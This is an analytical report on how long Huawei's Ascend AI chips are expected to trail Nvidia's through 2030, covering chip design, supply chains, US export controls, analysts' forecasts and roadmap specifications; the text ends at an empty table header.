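# How long Huawei's Ascend AI chips will trail Nvidia's: the estimates to 2030 and their evidence

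## AI chips, Huawei's suppliers and US export controls

Huawei's Ascend processors, the leading Chinese-designed AI chips, will probably trail those of the American company Nvidia in speed and supporting software until at least 2030. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, estimated that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind in performance throughout that period.

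Nvidia and Huawei compete for the same Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that the company had about 95% of China's AI chip market before US export controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026). The same article cites the research firm Bernstein, which estimates that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% in 2025 and forecasts 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026. An analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research put Nvidia's 2025 share at 55%, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Either way, Huawei's gain is weak evidence about the quality of its chips, because US controls kept Nvidia's better products out of China for long stretches and Beijing urged local firms to buy domestic ones. Epoch AI observes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia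 hardware when they can get it.

### The parts of an AI chip

In the industry, "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon (a die) or the finished package that holds several dies, so production figures can differ severalfold depending on which an analyst counts. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 complete chips, because it lacked memory to go with them. Estimates of complete chips also differ, and Epoch AI later put the 2025 figure at 800,000.

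The logic die does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it holds, how fast they run and how steadily data reaches them. The number of units depends on the area of the die and the density of its transistors, the tiny switches that make up every circuit. Density depends on the process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "7 nm". These names no longer describe any real dimension on the chip, so analysts compare nodes by millions of transistors per square millimetre.

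A die can be no larger than roughly 850 mm², about the largest area that a lithography machine, which prints circuits on silicon with light, can expose at once. Even below that limit, a larger die is more likely to contain one of the defects scattered across a silicon wafer, so the yield (the share of dies that work) drops quickly as area grows. Designers who want more computing power in one chip therefore place several logic dies side by side.

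High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits beside the logic dies. Manufacturers make it by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The stacks hold the AI model and the data it is working on, and pass both to the logic dies through thousands of very fine wires. A circuit board cannot carry wires that dense, so the logic dies and the memory rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with copper wiring and no active circuits. The interposer and everything on it make up the package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which first shipped in late 2024, join two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in this way. If this final assembly fails, the good dies and memory in the package can go to waste, so a larger package puts more money at risk.

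### Training and inference

AI developers need chips for training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running a vast amount of text or other data through the model and correcting its errors. Inference is using the trained model, for instance to answer a question.

Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips at once. The chips have to exchange results continually, and their arithmetic units sit idle whenever the network or software is slow. By McGuire's figures, the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Analysts cited in AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) say Chinese developers still often rely on American chips to train such models.

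Inference has two stages, each limited by a different part of the chip. In prefill, the model reads the user's whole prompt. It can process all the tokens (fragments of text) in parallel, so the chip uses each weight it reads from memory in many calculations, and the speed of the logic die limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must reread the weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Decode does little arithmetic per byte read, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

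As a rough example, suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second needs 25 milliseconds to read them, so it can generate at most 40 tokens per second for a single user. At 1.6 terabytes per second, reading them takes 62.5 milliseconds, and the limit falls to 16 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic would not raise either limit. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users with each read of the weights, but the chip must still read each user's cache separately.

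Huawei gives those two bandwidths for the two versions of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. Both versions use the same logic die. The 950PR, which Huawei intends for prefill, has the slower memory. The 950DT has the faster memory and suits decode.

### Measuring computing power

The computing power that a company can really use is a product of three quantities:

useful computing power = peak speed per chip × number of chips × utilisation

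Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. McGuire's comparison of Chinese and American output and Epoch AI's main measure both leave it out and multiply peak speed by the number of chips, because nobody outside the companies has good figures for utilisation across whole fleets.

Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) so that it can add them up. The H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. A chip's H100e score is its FP8 peak divided by that figure. The Ascend 950DT reaches about 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP8, so it counts as about half an H100.

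The conversion needs an adjustment for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, because it does not support FP8 directly. Epoch AI divides the 910C's speed in FP16, the 16-bit format, by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 trillion operations per second. This ratio is fair for work that needs 16 bits, but it overstates the 910C about twofold for work that an H100 can do in FP8, because the H100 doubles its speed in FP8 and the 910C does not.

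The score's larger omission is memory. The 950PR and the 950DT have the same logic die and therefore the same score, but the 950DT can read its memory two and a half times as fast, which is the main factor in their relative decode speed. Epoch AI therefore treats the H100-equivalent as an on-paper figure and also reports output by memory bandwidth, where Huawei does somewhat better.

Software and networking determine how much of a chip's peak speed is achieved in use. SemiAnalysis tested two programs for serving AI models on the same model of Nvidia rack, at about the same response speed for each user. Epoch AI reports that one program delivered 1,920 tokens per second per chip and the other 9,228, nearly five times as many. Such programs run on the chip through another layer of software, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Ascend. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI judges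 it to be years behind CUDA. If so, comparisons of peak speed make Huawei's position look better than it is.

Even without that allowance, Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will produce only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is expected to make about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the speed on paper, and the two gaps multiply.

### Who makes the parts

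Huawei and Nvidia both rely on other companies to make their logic dies and HBM. Huawei designs its chips through its HiSilicon unit and depends on Chinese factories, while Nvidia buys from the leading firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

| | Huawei Ascend | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei (HiSilicon) | Nvidia |
| Logic dies | SMIC | TSMC |
| HBM | CXMT, XMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
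| Software layer | CANN | CUDA |

SMIC is China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry with the most advanced processes. CXMT is China's largest memory manufacturer, and XMC is a smaller one. Both are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

The table describes Huawei's future supply chain better than its past one. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 in breach of US controls, and Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Ascend output up to 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what SMIC and CXMT can produce unaided. The Ascend 950 is a better test, since Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC.

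### The controls on making chips

Huawei relies on Chinese factories because of US policy. In May 2019, the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. HiSilicon could still send its designs to outside manufacturers that used American technology and software, which US officials regarded as a loophole, according to *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei* by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent.

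The US Commerce Department closed it a year later by amending its export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). The amendment extended the foreign-produced direct product rule, which allows American law to cover goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. It took effect on 15 May 2020, but manufacturers could keep shipping certain items already in production until 14 September, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign Produced Direct Products* (2020). TSMC, which had made HiSilicon's most advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei when that period ended.

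On 7 October 2022, the United States extended its controls from Huawei to China as a whole. The new rules barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. The A100 was Nvidia's last AI chip made on a 7 nm process, the class of process SMIC now uses to make Ascend dies.

China also lacks extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most important equipment for making more advanced chips. They use light of a much shorter wavelength than the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so they can print finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has withheld a licence to export them to China since 2019, before the October 2022 rules. SMIC therefore has to expose the same layer several times with DUV machines, which slows production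 and raises costs. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, and it expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until at least the end of the decade. Huawei plans to get past that limit by stacking logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding.

Analysts have disagreed sharply about whether these measures work. In August 2023 Huawei returned to the 5G business with the Mate60 Pro smartphone, after the controls had cut it off from American chips, design software and equipment, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Within weeks, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared in *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were clearly failing. McGuire, writing after the US government's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, took Huawei's position as proof that they were working. Patel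 and colleagues judged the controls by whether Chinese firms could still advance, and the phone was good evidence that they could. McGuire judged them by comparing the speed and number of Huawei's AI chips with Nvidia's, which is more relevant to estimating when Huawei might catch up.

The US restricted memory last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, with compliance due on 31 December for most provisions, according to a US government bulletin, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). The rule created a control-list entry for HBM, which Thompson Hine notes covers both US HBM and foreign HBM that falls under the direct product rule. Without covering foreign HBM, the rule would have had little effect, because two of the three big suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix,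 are South Korean. The rule came too late to stop Chinese firms from building up a large stockpile of foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

Policy on buying finished chips has been less steady. The H200 decision relaxed it, but according to Kok, Yew and Ng, by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping that chip to China despite holding some licences, and Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 of the chips to enter from Hong Kong. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 forbids data centres outside the United States from renting significant amounts of computing power to Chinese clients unless they have a licence.

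## What experts have said about the gap and its end date

In November 2026, as the United States tightened its controls, press reports credited experts with the view that Ascend chips would stay well behind Nvidia's in performance and ecosystem until about 2030. A chip's ecosystem is the software and tools for it and the developers who know how to use them. The view may well be right, but it cannot be traced to a named expert. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP that Deccan Chronicle published on 27 November, opens by citing unnamed experts on a different point, that the restrictions were cutting access to chips in the short term, which gave Beijing another reason to speed up development of its own.

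In October 2025 Stephen Wu, a former AI software engineer who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP there was no guarantee that China would match Nvidia in every respect, including chips, memory, networks and software, by 2030 or any later date, according to Channels TV (2025). ADBN TV's version of the story, *China Accelerates Chip Race To Challenge US Tech Dominance*, adds that industry analysts think China may need five to ten years to close the gap. It also quotes Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, who saw significant gaps in performance, energy efficiency and "ecosystem maturity".

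The November 2026 claim contains the same elements. AFP was also still quoting Stephen Wu that month, in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), though about how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips abroad. The date may therefore have been circulating since 2025. If so, it predates both the Ascend 950 and Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output.

### Two meanings of "until 2030"

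Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's until "at least" 2030. Its forecast ends that year, and it says Huawei may eventually catch up but is unlikely to do so by then. Somala and Bye (2026) are blunter in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch AI's own summary of the work. Asked whether Huawei can close the gap, they answer "almost certainly not", and they put the lag at around four years in both the speed of its chips and the total computing power it produces.

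Epoch AI's dates are hard to reconcile with the more hopeful reading. It expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. To catch up by late 2030, Huawei would have to make as much progress in two years as Nvidia makes in the six years from late 2024. The one big change Huawei plans is the first Ascend with stacked logic dies, due in 2030, two years after Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack its own.

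Still, it makes sense to end the forecast in 2030, because stacked Ascend chips and Chinese EUV machines could both change the trend in the 2030s, and nobody can yet estimate by how much.

The other speakers mostly use 2030 in the same open-ended way. Stephen Wu would not promise parity even after 2030, and his demanding standard for it included networking and software. For the analysts who gave a range of five to ten years from October 2025, or late 2030 to late 2035, 2030 is the earliest date rather than the most likely one. McGuire gives no date for parity in his Council on Foreign Relations analysis. The closest he comes is an estimate that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

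The year 2030 may come up so often partly because it is also the deadline for Chinese targets. China aims to lead the world in AI by then, but *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published by the security company Recorded Future in May 2025, judged it unlikely to gain a lasting lead by that date. Thirteen executives of Chinese semiconductor firms have committed to 80% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2030, up from 33% in 2024, according to The Deep Dive's *China Is Building a World Without Nvidia*. The industry could reach that target largely with ordinary chips for cars and appliances while its AI chips still trailed Nvidia's by years.

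### Original estimates and repeated ones

Epoch AI and McGuire each calculated the speed gap between individual chips, and their results agree closely. In December 2025, McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as fast as Huawei's and expected the ratio to reach 17 by 2027. Epoch AI estimates a ratio of about seven for 2026 and 17.5 for 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates rely on the companies' announced specifications and release dates. If Nvidia or Huawei departs from those plans, both estimates will be wrong.

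Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra racks have slipped to 2028. Huawei raised its targets in September 2026. Epoch AI's full report describes a plan to make Ascend chips four times as fast over two generations. Somala and Bye, writing a week after Huawei's change, describe a plan to make them seven times as fast, helped by a design that favours low-precision number formats.

They still concluded that Huawei would remain around four years behind, which may now be slightly too long. At seven times the Ascend 950's 4-bit speed, the Ascend 970 would roughly match Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip. If Huawei delivers that in 2028, the lag in 4-bit speed will be closer to three years.

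McGuire and Epoch AI disagree much more about the number of chips. McGuire wrote that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That calculation holds for Ascend chips with Chinese-made HBM, where Epoch AI also finds Nvidia nearly 200 times ahead in 2026, but not for Ascend chips as a whole. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, and a hundred times that is 88 million, close to what it expects from Nvidia in 2028. McGuire's "virtually impossible" is therefore too strong if it is based on that calculation, although Huawei could not increase production a hundredfold in a year or two.

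McGuire also argues, in the title of the analysis, that export controls should remain, and a wide, growing gap supports that argument. Epoch AI recommends no policy in its report, though it attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls.

Two articles repeat these estimates without adding calculations of their own, so they are not independent confirmation. Market researcher TrendForce's *U.S. Council* repeats McGuire's ratio of 17. In September 2026, Epoch Times Taiwan's *調研揭中共喊超車無望 華為AI算力遠不及輝達* (2026) reported Epoch AI's findings, with a headline that presents them as proof that the Chinese Communist Party's talk of overtaking is hopeless. The newspaper has no connection with Epoch AI, despite its name.

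The analysts whom journalists quoted by name in November 2026 spoke from knowledge of the market and not from a model of the chips:

- Benjamin Ho, who researches Chinese equities at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.
- Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research said Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying its H20 and H200 chips.
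- Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Chinese developers were still training their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, according to China Money Network.
- Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told the same outlet's source, AFP, that Nvidia's chips make top-level AI work "faster and easier" but are "no longer the only path".

These remarks describe the market of late 2026 and give no date for parity. Su's is the best evidence about quality, since Chinese firms accept considerable trouble and legal risk to use Nvidia's chips. But given the waiting times Ho mentions, some of those firms may want Nvidia's chips because they cannot get enough Ascends.

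### Huawei's and Nvidia's own claims

According to Fortune (2025), Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Chinese state media in June 2025 that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind Nvidia's. This admission is more credible because it runs against Huawei's commercial interest. Epoch AI found a larger gap, with the Ascend 950 running at half the speed of an Nvidia chip two generations old.

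Huawei claims a lead in systems that join many chips. In September 2025 Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, said he was confident that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which joins 8,192 Ascend chips, would remain the most powerful system of its kind for the next few years. He added that it would "far exceed its counterparts across all major metrics".

The boast has a good argument behind it. Developers who train large models care how fast the whole system runs, so if Huawei can connect more chips than Nvidia does and keep them busy, a comparison of single chips will exaggerate its disadvantage. Epoch AI accepts much of this and calls large systems arguably the area where Huawei is most competitive, but it notes that Huawei has not published the internal bandwidth measurements that outsiders would need to check the claim. Better connections can raise utilisation, but each SuperPoD still uses thousands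 of chips from Huawei's limited supply.

By September 2026 Huawei had become more ambitious. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that another rotating chairman, Wang Tao, was preparing to present the Ascend 960, due to go on sale in 2027, as part of an effort to replace Nvidia in China and compete with it abroad. The article says Huawei still trailed Nvidia's top chips.

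Nvidia's Jensen Huang has rated his Chinese rivals more highly than most outside analysts have. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said on a podcast in 2025, according to AllMind (2025), and concluded that Nvidia had to "go compete". In June 2026 he called Chinese competitors "giants" in an Associated Press interview carried by ABC News.

Huang's view deserves attention because he has competed with Huawei for the same orders and presumably hears from Chinese customers what they think of both products. He also has investors to reassure, and praising a rival does not help with that. But Nvidia has had a larger interest in Huawei looking strong. Huang pressed Washington for years to allow more sales to China, and the stronger Huawei looks, the more pointless the controls seem. He also gave no measure that anyone could check. "Nanoseconds" is a figure of speech, and a company can be a giant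 in its home market because its government keeps competitors out.

Huang has exaggerated before, or at least spoken loosely. He said that Nvidia's share of AI accelerators in China had "now dropped to zero" and that US policy had "already largely backfired", according to Sentinel's *Nvidia China market share collapse amid US export restrictions*, a news digest. But the research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chips at 34% in the first half of 2026, still ahead of Huawei's 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huang may have meant new sales of particular products.

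Huang left Nvidia on 12 November 2026 amid allegations about chip smuggling to China, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. In early December he told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia would not want to be accused again of being "too cosy with China". Huang may therefore talk up Chinese rivals less in future, regardless of how good their chips are.

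### Whether controls speed up Chinese chips

The more serious argument from Huang's side is that the controls are creating Nvidia's future competitors. Many people who otherwise disagree on most things share some version of it. In Singapore, *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) reported analysts' view that Chinese firms would come under pressure in the short term but that the shock could speed up domestic chip development. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that past restrictions had not stopped China's progress and that new ones could prompt more innovation at home (Zhang, 2026, *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*). The paper made the same case ten days later in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026).

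In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) reported on 30 November that Chinese analysts accepted that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power. The analysts were more optimistic about affordable AI services than about training frontier models. These concessions are more informative than the article's main argument because it appeared in a state newspaper, which has a strong incentive to present US policy as futile.

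The argument is roughly that when Chinese firms cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they buy Huawei's, and Huawei can spend the revenue on better chips. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, largely because of orders for the 950PR, according to *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Chinese factories gain too. Xu told Huawei's 2025 conference that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* largely endorses this account.

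Huawei's software may benefit most. Nvidia's software is good partly because the leading AI laboratories run demanding workloads on it and report what breaks. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories, which are short of chips and have to use Ascend, could do the same for Huawei, and might share more about their models than American firms do. It thinks this process has barely begun.

However, extra demand raises output only if factories can make more chips. SMIC is close to full capacity and Huawei's customers are already queuing, so more Chinese orders will lengthen the queue before they increase production. Even with more money, Huawei and SMIC also cannot quickly buy what the export controls block, especially EUV machines and foreign HBM.

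Events in 2026 also weakened Huang's case for selling China more Nvidia chips. In May the US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Deep Dive, but China chose not to order them. Beijing kept promoting domestic chips even when American ones were available. Huang's defenders can reply that, after years of controls, China had already learned not to rely on American suppliers. Tan Kong Yam, an emeritus professor of economics at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, made a similar point in November, saying the lesson for China was that it could not depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders.

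Much of the disagreement disappears if one considers the export controls' effects on Huawei's chips and on China's factories separately. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still order its logic dies from TSMC and its memory from South Korea, as it did whenever it found a way, and its Ascend chips would be faster. SMIC and CXMT would then lack a large customer and be under less pressure to improve. The controls can therefore speed up Chinese manufacturing while slowing down Ascend. Huawei would benefit later, once Chinese factories could make better chips than it could otherwise obtain, and none of Epoch AI's estimates put that before 2030.

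### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts from 2025 can now be checked, and the results are mixed. That year SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could ship 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Cafetech in English's *Why China no longer wants US AI chips*. Epoch AI later reached the same number, but this is only modest confirmation because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis and neither figure is a count of deliveries. McGuire had used a much lower SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 complete chips. If 800,000 is right, that estimate was too low by a factor of about three or four, probably because Huawei had more foreign memory than analysts assumed.

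Huawei's timetable has held up fairly well. In September 2025 the company promised to ship the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, with HBM of its own design and a bandwidth of up to 1.6 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025). Mass production began on time and the chip has the promised bandwidth. But Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably not the promised HBM and is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower kind used in phones and laptops.

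At the time, Bernstein analyst Qingyuan Lin saw the same roadmap as a sign of both confidence in China's supply chain and how far Huawei still lagged, according to TechRepublic's *Huawei Touts ’62 Times Quicker’ AI Chips to Overwhelm Nvidia*. His view has proved fair. The next large system on the roadmap, the 8,192-chip SuperPoD, is due before the end of 2026.

Enthusiasts' predictions were less accurate. *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, from the investor newsletter Convequity, predicted that the Ascend 950 would match Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and that the 960 would match Blackwell. The 950 has about half the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It roughly matches the H100 only if you compare its 4-bit peak with the H100's 8-bit peak.

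Forecasters also seem to have overestimated how quickly Huawei would gain market share. Tom's Hardware reported that Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in 2026. IDC put it at 34% in the first half of 2026, though the two firms may count the market differently. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, so the full-year figure could be lower, but reaching 8% would require a very large drop.

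Epoch AI's own comparisons show how a forecast that extends a trend can fail. Its earlier article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on paper. The best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but only three times as fast by the time of the Ascend 910C. At that rate, China would have caught up in about 2031 or 2032. Instead, the ratio more than doubled within one generation, to about seven. Part of the increase comes from a change in the number format used, because the newer comparison uses the 4-bit format FP4, and the 910C has no native support even for FP8. Part of it is probably real, since the Ascend 950 relies less on TSMC's dies than the 910C did.

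## Chip specifications and product roadmaps

Nvidia and Huawei publish roadmaps that give the speed, memory and release dates of their AI chips well in advance, and most estimates of how far Huawei trails start from those roadmaps. Analysts calculate the lag by finding the first Nvidia chip that matched a Huawei chip's performance and counting the years between their releases. The result depends on which measure of performance they compare and which edition of the roadmaps they use.

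Huawei published a three-year roadmap in September 2025, as Fortune reported. A year later, Huawei brought part of it forward, and the table below uses the revised version. Speeds are in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of floating-point operations per second. The table excludes the higher "sparse" speeds that Nvidia also advertises, which a chip reaches only when it can skip many zeros in the data.

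| Chip | Ships | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | none (0.8 in FP16) | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
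| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 4.5 | 9 | up to 192 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | up to 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 or 2028 | about 19 | about 38 | about 256 | about 31 |

The figures for the older Ascends match Tom's Hardware's summary of the 2025 roadmap and Epoch AI's report. Those for the 960 and 970 come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian trade report on the revised plan. Nvidia's figures are the company's own, except those for Rubin Ultra. Its specification is still uncertain, so the table uses Epoch AI's median estimates and assumes FP8 runs at half the speed of FP4, as it does on Rubin.

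### From specifications to a lag in years

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei trails Nvidia by four years because the Ascend 950DT has half the FP8 speed of the H100, a 2022 chip. But if Huawei's chip is only half as fast as the H100 four years later, the gap is more than four years. The two chips are equally fast if the Ascend's FP4 speed is compared with the H100's FP8 speed. That comparison favours Huawei, but it has some justification because the H100 has no FP4 mode and developers are moving towards shorter number formats.

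Epoch AI's other main comparison, between the Ascend 970 and the B200, also gives a four-year lag. This fits Huawei's 2025 roadmap. According to Lockwood's reference notes on AI hardware, which draw on Huawei's keynotes and technical papers, the roadmap scheduled the 970 for the last quarter of 2028 with 8 PFLOPS in FP4, compared with 9 for the B200.

Epoch AI's comparison of the two companies' best chips in 2026 puts Nvidia's B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 and Huawei's Ascend 950 at 2, a ratio of 6.75. The ratio in FP8 is only about 4.5, because the B300 is 50% faster than Nvidia's earlier B200 in FP4 but no faster in FP8. As a rough check, Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026 imply that the average Nvidia chip is equivalent to about 3.9 H100s and the average Ascend to 0.59, a ratio of 6.6, which is close to the FP4 figure.

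### How a steady lag can produce a growing gap

Epoch AI expects the ratio to rise from about 7 to 17.5 within a year while the lag stays at around four years. The two forecasts look contradictory, but they are compatible if Nvidia is speeding up. Suppose Nvidia's best chip becomes *g* times as fast every year, and Huawei's best chip always matches what Nvidia shipped *L* years earlier. Then:

performance ratio = *g*^*L*

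With a lag of four years, growth of 1.6-fold a year gives a ratio of about 7 (1.6⁴ is 6.6), and growth of 2.05-fold a year gives about 17.5. The ratio can therefore more than double without Huawei slowing down.

The widening ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's chip speeds reflects Nvidia's pace more than Huawei's. The Ascend 950 in FP4 is almost exactly as fast as the H100 in FP8, so a newer Nvidia chip's speed relative to the 950 is nearly the same as its speed relative to the H100. When each chip uses its fastest format, the B300 is 6.8 times as fast as the H100, and Rubin is 17.7 times as fast. Rubin follows the H100 by about four years, so Nvidia's chip speeds grew an average of 2.05-fold a year.

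Half of that gain came from halving the number of bits used to store each number. In FP8 alone, Rubin is 8.8 times as fast as the H100, or 1.72-fold growth a year. For a developer whose work needs 8-bit precision, a four-year lag would mean that Nvidia's chips were about 9 times as fast as Huawei's.

The formula also implies that Huawei would catch up slowly even if it kept to its plans. The revised roadmap includes an Ascend 980 for 2029 with 28 PFLOPS in FP4. That is 14 times the speed of the 950 after three years, or 2.4-fold growth a year. If Nvidia kept growing 2.05-fold a year, Huawei would make about 1.2 years of Nvidia's progress each year. A four-year lag would shrink to a little over three years by late 2029 and would take more than fifteen years to close.

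Such calculations assume smooth growth, but neither company's chips improve smoothly. Nvidia may gain little from Rubin to Rubin Ultra and then a great deal from Feynman, which it plans for 2028 with stacked logic dies. Without a published speed for Feynman, nobody can calculate the ratio for 2028 or later from specifications.

### The 17-fold gap forecast for 2027

Epoch AI does not say which chips it compared to get its ratio of 17.5, but two pairs fit. Rubin's 35 PFLOPS is 17.5 times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. A Rubin Ultra twice as fast as Rubin, at 70 PFLOPS, would also be 17.5 times as fast as the 4 PFLOPS that Huawei first planned for the Ascend 960. The first pair seems more likely because it follows directly from Epoch AI's comparison for 2026.

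Newer information roughly halves the ratio in both cases. If Epoch AI compared Rubin with the 950, the ratio falls to 8.75 (35 PFLOPS against 4) when the 960DT arrives in early 2027. If it used the faster Rubin Ultra, that chip is now likely to arrive later and be slower than expected. Epoch AI's median estimate for Rubin Ultra is 38 PFLOPS, or 9.5 times the 960DT, with a range of one to two times Rubin's speed.

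McGuire reached the ratio of 17 somewhat differently, by comparing the best chip that each company sells, or plans to sell, in each half-year. The comparison uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules. TPP multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. The Ascend 910C scores 12,800 (800 trillion operations per second times 16 bits) and the Ascend 950 only 8,000, which is why McGuire wrote that Huawei's next chip would be worse than its current one.

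Lockwood lists the fastest 950DT at 547 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats, about a third below the 910C. But the 950 is faster than the 910C in FP8, and two and a half times as fast if the work can use FP4. Comparing the chips by TPP alone therefore makes the 950 look like a simple step backwards, although Huawei redesigned it for shorter formats.

McGuire's figure of 17 probably compares Rubin Ultra with the 960, which was to be Huawei's best chip in late 2027. The 960 was to have a TPP of 16,000, and 17 times that is 272,000, or 68 PFLOPS in FP4. Only a Rubin Ultra nearly twice as fast as Rubin would reach that. By TPP, Rubin itself would be 11 times as fast as the 910C and 8.75 times as fast as the 960. So McGuire and Epoch AI may have reached nearly the same number from different pairs of chips. McGuire's figure also falls to about 9 with the lower estimate for Rubin Ultra.

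On the dates now announced, the ratio will jump about instead of rising steadily:

| Period | Chips compared | FP4 ratio | Bandwidth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
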